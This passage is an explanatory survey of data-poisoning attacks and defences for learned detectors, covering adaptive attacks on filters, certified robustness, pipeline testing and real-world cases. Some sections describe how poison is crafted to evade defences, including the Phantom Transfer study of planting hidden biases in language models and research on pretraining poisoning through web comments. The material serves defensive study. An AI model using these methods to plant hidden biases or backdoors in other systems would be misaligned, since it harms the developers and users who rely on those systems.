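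The result applies only partly to detectors, because an adversary can make a regression label slightly wrong but can only flip a comment's label between "abusive" and "harmless". The nearest equivalent is to flip labels where few neighbouring comments contradict the new label. The study still shows that an adversary can get past a defence without knowing what it is. Many filters rely on the assumption that poison looks unusual, and an adversary can guess this.

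The same study proposes a new defence, BayesClean, which accounts for the model's uncertainty when deciding which records are too far from the prediction. It did better than most of the other defences when the poison was stealthy and plentiful. But those attacks were not designed to get past BayesClean, so its good results, like those of the earlier defences, may not hold against an adversary who knows how it works.

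### When the defender knows the attack

An evaluation can also vary what the defender knows, as *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) did with language models. A "teacher" model answered everyday requests from a set of 52,000, with instructions to be brief and to love a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team discarded every answer that seemed to mention or favour the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name it when asked for their favourite leader or country. In one set of tests with three models and Reagan as the subject, the attack succeeded 6%, 74% and 96% of the time, compared with 0% after training on clean answers.

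The study compares two kinds of defender. A "basic" defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know the method or the subject, while an "oracle" defender knows both. In one defence, the basic defender has a language model read 1,000 answers, list any suspicious themes and remove the matching answers. The oracle defender instead gives the model a full description of the attack, including the subject. The team confirmed that its defences worked against more ordinary attacks, but none of the 11 it tried consistently stopped this one. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison could identify which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

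The oracle defender's failure is less surprising than it looks. The defender used GPT-5.1-mini, and the team had already used the same model, with an explanation of the attack, to discard suspicious answers when preparing the poison. The remaining answers had already passed much the same test, so this part of the experiment resembles an adaptive attack. The failure of the other defences, such as rewriting every answer, is more informative.

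The control removed 10% of the answers at random, so it is a fair comparison only for filters that remove about that much. For other filters, the experimenter should remove as many answers at random as the filter does, as Li and colleagues did for TraceGuard.

A detector experiment can reuse both the control and the two levels of defender, but the result is harder to transfer. In the main tests, all the training answers were poisoned, so no filter could have left a mostly clean set. Success also depended on the poisoned share rather than the count, with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoors needed a near-constant number. An outsider who controls 2% of a platform's labels is therefore in a much weaker position than this attacker. A moderator can also spot a false label on a threat by reading one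 comment, whereas this poison was a slight tendency spread over thousands of answers. The closest case for a detector might be an operator who buys an entire training set of synthetic comments from one dishonest supplier.

### When more poison helps the defender

A drift detector picks out new items that differ from the training data, so that analysts can check them before the main detector gets them wrong. It works much like a quarantine with human review, but it is also a learned model, so an adversary can poison it. Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector. A malicious program counted as a success only if the classifier labelled it harmless and the drift detector did not send it to analysts. In most tests, the drift detector sent analysts the 500 most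 unusual of a month's 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps.

The adversary knew a random 10% of the programs in the original training set and used them to build an imitation of the operator's models. It could not falsify labels, so it planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmless programs, which the operator then labelled correctly and used for retraining. After retraining, the adversary added the same trigger to malware.

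More poison generally makes such an attack more effective against a malware classifier alone, but it could lower the overall success rate against the classifier together with a drift detector called CADE. CADE compresses each program into a few numbers and measures how far these lie from the centre of each class. It also learns to reconstruct the program from these numbers, so it has to keep different programs apart. According to the researchers, added poisoned programs fill up the space near the centre of the harmless class, so CADE learns to put programs with the trigger further out, where they look unusual and go to the analysts.

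On the Android data, the attack did much worse when the adversary designed the trigger with an imitation of CADE's model than with an imitation of the malware classifier. With the CADE imitation, the adversary aimed for the centre of the harmless class, which was already crowded. Knowing about a defence therefore doesn't guarantee a good attack on it, and an adaptive attack may fail because the experimenter designed it badly.

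The experiment simplifies retraining by adding only the adversary's new programs to the training set. Retraining would normally also add honest programs that had drifted, and these might change how much poison it takes to crowd the space.

### Is full knowledge a fair test?

An outsider who votes on comments is unlikely to have the platform's 100,000 records, its filter's cut-off and its test set. Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model and data perfectly, but they call this unrealistic in practice. Missing knowledge can make a great difference to an attack, as it did to the malware attacks in the tests of the FAIL model. An operator who requires a filter to withstand an all-knowing adversary might reject one that would stop every adversary it will actually face, or choose one that holds back far too much clean data.

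The usual reason for assuming the adversary has full knowledge is that it gives a worst case. Koh and colleagues appeal to the principle of security by design, under which a defence should hold even against an adversary who has more information than is likely. They add that the adversary sometimes knows more than the operator. For example, someone who wants a fake-news detector to pass everything from one website knows which pages matter, while the operator doesn't know the site is a target.

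The case for testing against an adversary with full knowledge of the defence seems stronger, mainly because the operator can't check what an adversary knows. The standard filters are public, and an adversary can learn about a cut-off by submitting records and watching what happens to them. A test with full knowledge measures how much protection the filter provides without secrecy. Secrecy still has some value, so results from tests against adversaries who know less are also useful.

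"Worst case", however, describes only what the adversary knows. As with the searches for harmful label flips, the measured harm is a lower bound on the harm an attack within the budget could do. Only a proof that covers every such attack can give an upper bound. Koh and colleagues expected more sophisticated filters to defeat their attacks, and new attacks to defeat those filters.

### Results for each level of knowledge and each budget

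A single catch rate or attack success rate is therefore not enough to evaluate a defence. The experimenter should report results for adversaries with no, partial and full knowledge of the defence, using several budgets at each level. The adversary's knowledge of the features and training data should stay the same across levels, so that only its knowledge of the defence changes.

For the comment platform's neighbour filter, an adversary with partial knowledge might know the method but not the cut-off or the trusted set used to tune it. The attack success rates after retraining could look like this (the figures are invented):

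| False labels | No filter | Adversary unaware of the filter | Method known | Method, cut-off and trusted set known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| 500 | 75% | 10% | 45% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 30% | 25% | 90% |

With 500 false labels, the filter cuts the adversary's success rate from 75% to 10% if the adversary is unaware of it, but only to 70% if the adversary knows everything about it. Almost all of its protection against an attack of this size therefore depends on secrecy. An operator might still use the filter, but should keep the cut-off and the trusted set secret and plan for a leak.

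The 25% in the bottom row understates what such an adversary could do. Someone with 2,000 false labels could use only 500, which succeeded 45% of the time, or ignore what they know about the filter, which succeeded 30% of the time. The adversary may not realise that either choice would work better, but a worst-case figure has to allow for both. The experimenter should report 45% for that entry and try to design a better attack. In general, each entry should be the highest success rate found with the same or less knowledge and the same or a smaller budget. The table has to include smaller budgets because, in the drift-detector study, a test with only the largest amount of poison could have missed the most successful attack.

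The filter's settings must be the same in every column. If the operator lowers the cut-off after seeing the informed attack, the adversary should be allowed to adapt again. The table should also include the share of clean data the filter withholds and a control that deletes data at random.

Release tests should also be evaluated against an adversary who knows them. An adversary who knows the platform's fixed set of known cases can choose targets that resemble none of them, and one who knows that the platform scores threats and spam separately can spread its targets over both. An adversary with full knowledge of these tests has the test records and the pass marks. The experimenter should also state who designed each attack and how much time and computing they used. People who have built a filter may not try very hard to break it, so a failed attack by an independent team is better evidence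 that the filter works.

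## How much corruption can be ruled out by proof?

Testing a detector against known attacks can't rule out a more damaging one, but a proof, often called a certificate, can limit the effect of every attack within a stated corruption budget. One kind of certificate proves that no such attack can change the detector's classification of a given comment. The other proves that no such attack can raise the detector's average loss above a stated bound.

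A certificate for a single prediction guarantees that the verdict won't change, but not that it is correct. A detector that passes every comment is perfectly robust, because no training data can change its verdicts. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the detector judges correctly and would provably still judge correctly under a given budget.

### A limit for every learner

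Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm, however much data and computing it uses. To guarantee an error rate below e in general, the corrupted share of the examples must stay below

e / (1 + e)

For an error rate of 5%, that is 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose there are two unusual phrases, A and B. In the first situation, A is abusive and B is harmless, and in the second it is the other way round. The abusive phrase appears in 5% of abusive comments, and the harmless one appears in 5% of harmless comments. All other comments are easy to judge.

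In the first situation, the adversary replaces 4.8% of the examples labelled "abusive" with examples of B. Genuine examples of A make up 5% of the remaining 95.2%, which is also 4.8% of the total, so the learner sees A and B equally often with that label. The adversary does the same with A among the harmless examples. In the second situation, it swaps the two phrases, and the learner receives exactly the same mixture. Whatever the learner decides about A and B, it has an error rate of at least 5% on one of the classes in one of the situations. If the adversary could corrupt only 3% of the examples, the genuine phrase would appear more often than the false one, and the learner could tell which was which with enough data.

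The limit depends on several assumptions. The adversary can corrupt only randomly chosen examples, but it can replace each of them with any content and label, and it knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm. The learner has to succeed for every possible mix of comments, including the one above, so a detector may do better than the limit on a particular dataset. The learner also has no trusted set, although a few independently checked examples of A would settle the question.

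A learner can also fail when corruption is below the limit. Kearns and Li show that a learner can tolerate a corrupted share below e/4, or 1.25% for an error rate of 5%, if it finds a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements with a large sample, but finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computing. With random label noise, a learner can tolerate any rate below one half for some kinds of rule. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially the lowest achievable error in several adversarial models.

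### Bounding the loss after a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm poisoning a particular dataset can do when the operator removes outliers and then trains a linear SVM. Their filter removes records too far from the centre of their class, using the L2 and slab rules that Koh and colleagues later attacked.

The bound relies on the fact that training picks the detector with the lowest total loss on the training data. Its total is therefore no higher than that of any other detector, including a cautious one chosen for the sake of the argument. For any such choice,

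loss of the trained detector ≤ average loss on the clean data + s × highest loss of any record that passes the filter

where s is the number of added records divided by the number of clean ones, and both terms on the right refer to the chosen detector. If its average loss on the clean data is 0.04, no permitted record has a loss above 2, and the adversary adds 3%, the bound is 0.04 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.10.

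To find a low bound, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted record that the current detector fits worst, then adjusts the detector to fit that record better. The records it finds also form an attack. If this attack does nearly as much harm as the bound allows, the bound is close to the true worst case.

The result is approximate. It treats loss on the clean training data as equal to loss on new data, which requires suitable regularisation, and it assumes that the filter removes no clean records.

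Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which no real operator has. The bound on average hinge loss stayed below 0.1 for classifiers separating handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, even when the adversary added 30% poison. Each misclassified item has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate could not exceed about 10%, and the attack they found produced at most 4%. On film reviews, an attack with 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The review data has 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives the adversary many ways to get harmful data past the filter.

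In practice, an operator calculates the centres from data that includes the poison. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the adversary adds 30% poison, all at one point in one class. The poison then makes up 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% of that class and moves its centre 37.5% of the way towards that point. This also turns the line between the centres, along which the slab rule measures distance, so the rule keeps records it would otherwise have removed. With centres calculated this way, the error on handwritten digits reached 37%, though the digits were still safe at 5% poison or less. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks rigorous guarantees when the adversary can move the centres.

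An operator with a trusted set could calculate the centres from that set instead, so the adversary couldn't move them. But a bound on the average loss, like an overall test score, gives little assurance about the specific inputs an adversary chooses to target.

### Smoothing over the labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) certifies individual predictions against label flips. In principle, its method trains many detectors, each on a copy of the training set in which each label is flipped with probability q, and returns the verdict that most of them give on the item.

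The random flips partly hide the adversary's. If the adversary flips one label, the method would sometimes have flipped that label anyway, so the mixture of training sets changes only slightly. If a large enough share p of the detectors agree, a few adversarial flips cannot reduce that share to half. With two classes, the verdict is safe against r flips if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × log(q / (1 − q)))

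With q = 0.4, agreement of 90% protects against 6 flips, 99% against 19 and 99.99% against 48. With q = 0.1, even 99% agreement does not protect against a single flip. More noise (a higher q) gives a larger guarantee for the same agreement, but it also makes agreement harder to reach, because each detector learns from worse labels. A more laborious calculation certifies about twice as many flips.

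Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear detector whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a bound on p directly, without random sampling or training thousands of detectors. The features must not depend on the suspect labels, so they could come from a model trained on other data.

On the pictures of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training examples, an adversary who attacked each test picture separately could change an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of them with 23 label flips. With smoothing, 81.3% of the pictures were certified correct against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, half the test pictures were certified correct against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training set. Without an attack, the smoothed classifier was less accurate than the undefended one at telling 1s from 7s, scoring 94.5% compared with 99.1%.

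### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a simpler argument that also covers inserted and deleted records. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k parts based only on the record itself. The operator trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new item. An inserted record enters only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 51 models vote on a comment, 36 for "abusive" and 15 for "harmless". Each changed vote narrows the gap of 21 by two. Ten insertions can change at most ten votes, which leaves the result at 26 to 25, so they cannot change the verdict, whatever they contain, but eleven might. In general, the number of insertions guaranteed not to change the verdict is half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

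The operator doesn't need the clean training set to use this guarantee. If the vote on the possibly poisoned data is 36 to 15, and the adversary made at most ten changes, the clean data would have produced the same verdict. The operator could also send comments with narrow votes to a moderator.

With k models voting, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 insertions. With five models, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive only two, because a third could make it 2 to 3. Yang and colleagues' malware test tried a voting defence with five parts and inserted up to 100 records per target. The attack's success there doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee against that many insertions.

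A label flip counts as two changes if the assignment rule uses the label, since the flip can move a record from one part to another, which changes both. Levine and Feizi's version for label flips assigns records by content alone, so each flip affects one vote. Each model can also learn from every record's content, but only from the labels in its own part. This version assumes that the adversary cannot alter or add content.

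The same reasoning should work for accounts. If the platform put all of an account's labels in the same part, each account could change only one vote, however many labels it sent. The adversary's 100 accounts could still change 100 votes, so the platform would need more than 200 models to guarantee even a unanimous verdict.

The guarantee can fail if other steps in the pipeline let one record affect several parts. A quarantine filter that compares each record with the whole dataset does this, because one inserted record might change which others the filter removes. The operator could avoid the problem by running the filter on each part separately. Training also has to be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, or votes could change by chance.

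Voting can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not work on a model trained only on clean data.

### What the vote costs

Each model learns from only 1/k of the records, so more parts mean weaker models. These are Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%:

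| Adversary | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts or deletes records | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Inserts or deletes records | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Inserts or deletes records | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Flips labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flips labels only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Flips labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

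Guarding against insertions greatly reduces accuracy. In Dey and Islam's tests on the same data, an ordinary classifier scored 92.6%, while the vote of 50 models scored 70.2%, with a guarantee that covered nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set. Splitting the data into more parts reduced even the guarantee, because the models became too weak to agree.

Accuracy barely fell against label flips, because the models shared features learned without labels from all 50,000 pictures. Even so, 392 flips are about 0.8% of the labels, well below the 3% that Dey and Islam tested.

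The guarantee can be much larger on an easy task. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a special version of the method was 95.5% accurate and guaranteed that every correct verdict would stay the same even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels were flipped. The digits' shapes probably separate the two classes so well that the labels are needed only to identify which group is which. Abusive comments are unlikely to separate from harmless ones that neatly.

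### Newer certificates

The voting certificate assumes that a single label flip can change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model can withstand. Suppose five models agree and each would need 20 flips to change its vote. The adversary has to change three votes to change the majority, which takes 60 flips, so the guarantee covers 59 flips instead of two.

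On CIFAR-10, their method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label flips, in the median, than the older calculation with 1,000 parts, so an operator may not need to split the data so finely. This result applies only to label flips, and the models were infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation for which the number of flips can be calculated exactly. For networks of ordinary size, they use a looser method.

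Other recent work certifies a single model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) seeks exact results for standard training, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) derives guarantees against an adversary who knows the data and every training detail. The main obstacle to exact answers is computation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the exact number of label changes needed to change the prediction for one item is NP-complete, even for a linear classifier. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) is practical only for a few hundred training records.

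*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends smoothing to more kinds of adversary. Its framework sets separate limits on the number of corrupted records, the change to each record's features and label, and the change to the item being judged. It could describe an adversary who slightly changes many files and later adds a faint trigger. However, it covers only adversaries who replace existing records, not those who insert new ones, as spammers do.

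### The lethal dose

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that better calculations can raise these guarantees only to N/n poisoned records among N, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs. It assumes that the adversary can insert and remove records and knows how the clean data is distributed.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this conjecture only for some simplified tasks, so it remains unproven for real detectors. In one task, m different items have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular item. In a training set of N records, that item appears about N/m times, so corrupting about that many records is enough to hide its true label. They also proved the conjecture for matching k groups of items to k labels, and for classes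 that form round, equally spread clouds of points.

If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence, provided that the models learn efficiently. Suppose N is 100,000 and a model needs 1,000 records to judge an item correctly 80% of the time. The operator can train 100 models, whose votes will split about 80 to 20, and the guarantee covers about 30 changes. The conjectured ceiling is on the order of 100. If a model needed only 500 records, the operator could train 200 models and cover about 60 changes. To test this idea, the researchers trained the voting models on artificially varied copies of their pictures, which helps a model learn from fewer examples. This roughly doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

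The conjecture concerns one item at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, because harming different items may require different poisoned records, and one set might not harm them all.

For chosen targets, the conjecture implies that rare kinds of abuse are the easiest to attack. Threats against reporters make up 300 of the platform's 100,000 comments. If a detector needs ten examples to recognise such threats, it needs a sample of about 3,300 comments, so N/n is only about 30. For a common insult that appears in 3,000 comments, the same calculation gives an N/n of about 300.

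## How is a full pipeline tested, and how far do the results carry over to real use?

Robustness certificates cover small poisoning budgets, and a filter elsewhere in the pipeline can invalidate them. To learn how often an attack gets through every stage, the experimenter has to run the whole pipeline many times on poisoned data and count the successful attacks.

### The grid of runs

The experimenter lists the settings to vary and runs every combination of them. For the comment platform, the grid could look like this:

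| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Type of corruption | Random flips, flips chosen to let abuse through, flips aimed at ten targets, a backdoor |
| Budget | 100, 500 or 2,000 corrupted records |
| Knowledge of the defence | None, partial, full |
| Quarantine | On or off |
| Random seed | 20 for each combination |

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 20 = 1,440 detectors. Random flips don't depend on what the adversary knows, so the experimenter can skip 240 detectors and train the other 1,200. The release tests need no extra training, because the experimenter can run them on every detector and record each result without acting on it.

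The grid also needs retraining runs on clean data, for example 20 with quarantine and 20 without. These runs show how much ordinary detectors vary and how often the defences raise false alarms.

The random seed should fix every random step, including the data split, the choice of poisoned records and the training. Running the pipeline twice per seed, once with quarantine and once without, gives pairs of detectors that start from the same poisoned data.

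Li and colleagues' tests of TraceGuard covered much of such a grid, including adversaries who knew the filter completely. Their results also show why an average is not enough. The filter's average catch rate was high, but the attack still succeeded more than 1% of the time in six of the 19 configurations, and some of the adversaries who knew the filter got past it. The tests covered only the filter and the retrained model, so they did not measure how many of the harmful models a release test would have rejected.

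### Four outcomes

The experimenter has to define harm before the first run. On the comment platform, a detector might count as harmful if it misjudges at least five of the ten targets, or if its false negative rate is at least three percentage points above the average of the clean runs. The clean runs should rarely cross these limits.

Each poisoned run then has one of four outcomes. The experimenter checks them in this order:

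- **Stopped by quarantine:** the detector trained without quarantine is harmful, and its partner trained with quarantine is not.
- **Stopped by validation:** quarantine did not stop the attack, but the release tests reject the detector.
- **Passed without harm:** the release tests accept the detector, and it stays within the limits.
- **Passed with harm:** the release tests accept the detector, and it exceeds a limit.

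Suppose the experimenter does 100 poisoned runs. Quarantine stops 40 of them, and validation stops 30 of the other 60. Of the 30 that pass both defences, 12 do harm, so the undetected-harm rate is 12 / 100 = 12%. Dividing by 30 instead would give 40%, the chance that an attack does harm once it gets through.

The 30 detectors that validation rejected are also worth examining, which is easy to do offline. If only 20 of them were harmful, the release tests prevented harm in 20 cases and rejected the other ten detectors unnecessarily.

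The 12% also depends on the experimenter's mix of attacks. If half the runs used random flips and none of those did harm, the rate is 0% for random flips and 24% for the other attacks. A real adversary will not pick attacks in the experimenter's proportions, so the test report should give a rate for each combination of settings and point out the worst.

### Multiplying miss rates

In this example, quarantine misses 60% of the runs, validation misses 50% of those that reach it, and 40% of the remainder do harm. Multiplying the three gives the right answer:

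60% × 50% × 40% = 12%

This works only because each rate describes the runs that got past the previous stage. Operators often have separate figures for each defence. Suppose one team ran the release tests with quarantine switched off and rejected 70 of the 100 poisoned detectors, for a miss rate of 30%. Multiplying that by quarantine's 60% miss rate gives an estimate of 18 runs getting past both defences, but the actual number is 30.

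The separate test was misleading because the 70 detectors it rejected included all 40 that quarantine can stop. Both defences easily catch large, one-sided attacks. The 60 runs that get past quarantine are harder to catch on average, and the release tests reject only half of them. Multiplying the miss rates from separate tests gives the correct combined miss rate only if the defences fail independently, which is unlikely when both rely on detecting obvious damage.

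Quarantine also withholds some clean data, which can lower a detector's score. The release tests may therefore reject more detectors after quarantine than they did in the separate test.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, multiplied conditional rates to estimate how often text planted in public web comments would reach a language model's training data. They planted nothing on live websites. They took stored copies of web pages, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the kind of software that model developers use:

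| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Such a rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. A planted comment would reach the training data from only 0.13% of all pages, but from 4% of pages with a comment section. The 3.4% of pages that have a comment section may also overstate how many are open to an outsider, since some comment sections require an account.

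Graf and colleagues also examined advertisements as a route for poisoning and found that the extracted pages contained no ad text. An experiment that inserted poisoned ads directly into the training data would therefore have measured the harm of an attack that could not happen.

Later training can also weaken an attack. In a separate test, models were trained to prefer one company over a rival, then trained further on clean examples of helpful and safe answers. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A test that stops before the last stage of training may therefore overstate the harm.

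### How many runs are enough?

If none of 20 independent runs does undetected harm, the true rate could still be well above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which 20 harmless runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%

Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. The 12 failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 20%.

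These calculations assume the runs are independent. If all 20 use the same false labels and differ only in the random numbers used in training, they show only whether that one set of labels gets through. Another set might get through more often, so the false labels should be chosen anew for each run. Even then, the bound applies only to that type of attack, with the same budget and the same level of attacker knowledge.

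### False alarms over a year

Suppose the release tests reject one of the 20 clean detectors, or 5%. A platform that retrains every week would then have two or three false alarms a year. If the adversary attacks in one week of that year, and the release tests reject 30% of attacked detectors as in the example, only about one in ten rejections would be due to an attack. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well start to release rejected detectors anyway.

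A stricter gate catches more attacks but also rejects more clean detectors, so a comparison of two pipelines should include both undetected harm and false rejections. If one pipeline has 12% undetected harm and 5% false rejections, and another has 8% and 20%, neither is better on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating a defence's properties together and plotting them against each other to show the available trade-offs. They add that published results on defences often can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions and methods.

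### Making the test resemble real use

Even a large, carefully scored grid of tests can describe a pipeline that nobody operates. Keeping the data in time order matters most, because shuffling gives the defences information from the future. Suppose a new slang word for a threat appears in week 10, and the adversary gets the first 20 comments that use it labelled "harmless". By week 14, honest voters have correctly labelled another 180. If the experimenter shuffles all the weeks together, a nearest-neighbour filter can use those 180 comments to pick out the false labels. A filter running in week 10 would have only the 20 false labels, which agree with each other. The experimenter should therefore train on the past, test on the future, and give every filter only the records that existed at the time.

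Late labels make this harder. As in the replay of dated feedback, the pipeline should use only the labels that had arrived by the day of retraining, but the experimenter needs the final, corrected ones to decide whether the detector did harm. If moderators take three weeks to check a label, the trusted set also lags by three weeks, so the release tests cannot cover a kind of abuse that began during that time.

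The test data should also contain harmful items in their real proportion. The malware datasets in the antivirus-label experiments were about half malware, but most streams of comments or files contain much less harmful material. Take a detector that catches 90% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 items, its flags would divide like this:

| Share of items that are harmful | Correct flags | False alarms |
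|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 |

Balanced data also makes a fixed number of flipped labels look less harmful. In a balanced set of 100,000 comments, flipping the labels of 2,000 abusive comments would corrupt 4% of the abusive class instead of 20%.

Duplicates need different treatment in a time-ordered test. People repost old comments, so a copy of a training comment can legitimately appear in a later week. Removing all copies would make the test data unlike the platform's, but keeping them lets a detector score well by recalling comments from training. Scoring new and repeated comments separately avoids both problems.

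The retraining schedule affects what happens after a defence has worked. If the release tests reject the detector in week 12, the platform keeps the one from week 11, which gradually becomes outdated. The poisoned data is still in the store in week 13 unless somebody has removed it. An experiment that trains the detector only once cannot show whether the platform recovers.

It cannot show the effect of repeated attempts either. With an undetected-harm rate of 12% per round, an adversary who tries in ten rounds would have a 1 − 0.88^10 = 72% chance of succeeding at least once if the rounds were independent. They probably aren't, because the same filter may stop the same attack every time, which would lower the figure, while an adversary who learns from each failure could raise it. Running the attack over several rounds measures the cumulative risk directly.

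Finally, someone has to review the comments that the filter holds back. At a quarantine rate of 5%, the platform holds 1,250 of each week's 25,000 comments. If each takes a moderator one minute, reviewing them takes about 21 hours a week. If the moderators can check only 1,000 a week, the backlog grows by 250 a week and reaches 13,000 after a year. The platform must then either train on unchecked comments, including any poisoned ones, or leave them out of the training data.

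Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear a tenth of the poisoned comments that the filter held back, a catch rate of 60% falls to 54%. A realistic test includes the reviewers' time limit and an estimated error rate, then repeats the run with a shorter limit and a higher error rate.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports from real use could show whether the attacks in the grid resemble what adversaries do, but the different kinds of report are easy to confuse. An operator may confirm that people tried to corrupt its data, that the corruption changed a model, or that the changed model did harm. A demonstration by researchers shows only that an attack can work.

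The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day because it was posting offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a real poisoning attack and say Tay updated itself from its conversations in real time. Microsoft confirmed an attack, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the chatbot's "commenting skills".

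It is less clear that the attack on Tay worked by poisoning. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), some of the messages reportedly came from users asking Tay to repeat their words, while Tay produced others itself. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything, so the repeated messages are not evidence of corrupted training. Tay was also not a detector, and its updates seem to have gone through nothing like the quarantine or release tests described here.

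Google's account of Gmail is closer to the comment platform's situation. The campaigns of false "not spam" reports that Bursztein described are confirmed attempts to poison a detector through its feedback. Vassilev and colleagues instead describe attackers who sent the filter millions of emails so that later malicious mail would go undetected. They date the attacks to about the same time as Tay, more than a year before the campaigns in Bursztein's account. Bursztein was reporting from inside Google, so his version is probably more reliable. He did not say whether any of the campaigns made the filter worse, and neither account gives a measured change in its error rate.

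Bursztein also reported a 2017 campaign in which users of the 4chan forum left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in two app stores. This was dishonest feedback on a large scale, but he did not say that the ratings trained a detector.

In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted similar ransomware files instead of votes. Vassilev and colleagues do not say how many detectors learned from the wrong verdicts or whether any computer became infected as a result.

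A more recent case involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to it. This is better evidence of an attempt than of successful poisoning, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can cite a page that was never in their training data. An experimenter could distinguish the effects of web search from those of poisoned training data by asking the same questions with search switched off.

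*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other agencies, bases its warnings about web data on demonstrations. Some image collections store only links, so anyone who buys an expired domain controls the pictures behind its links. The guide cites an estimate that an adversary could often buy control of enough of a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. It also cites an analysis suggesting that an adversary could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing pages shortly before a scheduled copy. These figures show that the attacks are cheap enough to worry about, but not how often they have happened.

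### Few reports and an unknown number of attacks

An attack becomes a public case only if the operator notices that something is wrong, works out that someone caused it deliberately, and then publishes it. Roughly,

reported cases = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as deliberate × share published

If 20% of attacks were noticed, 30% of those were recognised as attacks and 10% of those were reported (all invented figures), 100 attacks would lead to 0.6 reported cases. Each step can easily fail. A targeted attack hardly changes a detector's overall score, so nobody may notice it. A false label from a dishonest voter looks the same as one from a careless voter. A company that does recognise an attack has reasons to keep quiet, since a report could embarrass it and help future attackers.

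The known cases are therefore likely to be the most conspicuous ones, such as a chatbot that insults people in public or a flood of false reports. They justify including large bursts of false feedback in the grid, but not leaving out small targeted attacks. The lack of reports doesn't show that hidden attacks are common, though, since an adversary who can get a message past a filter by rewording it may not need to poison anything.

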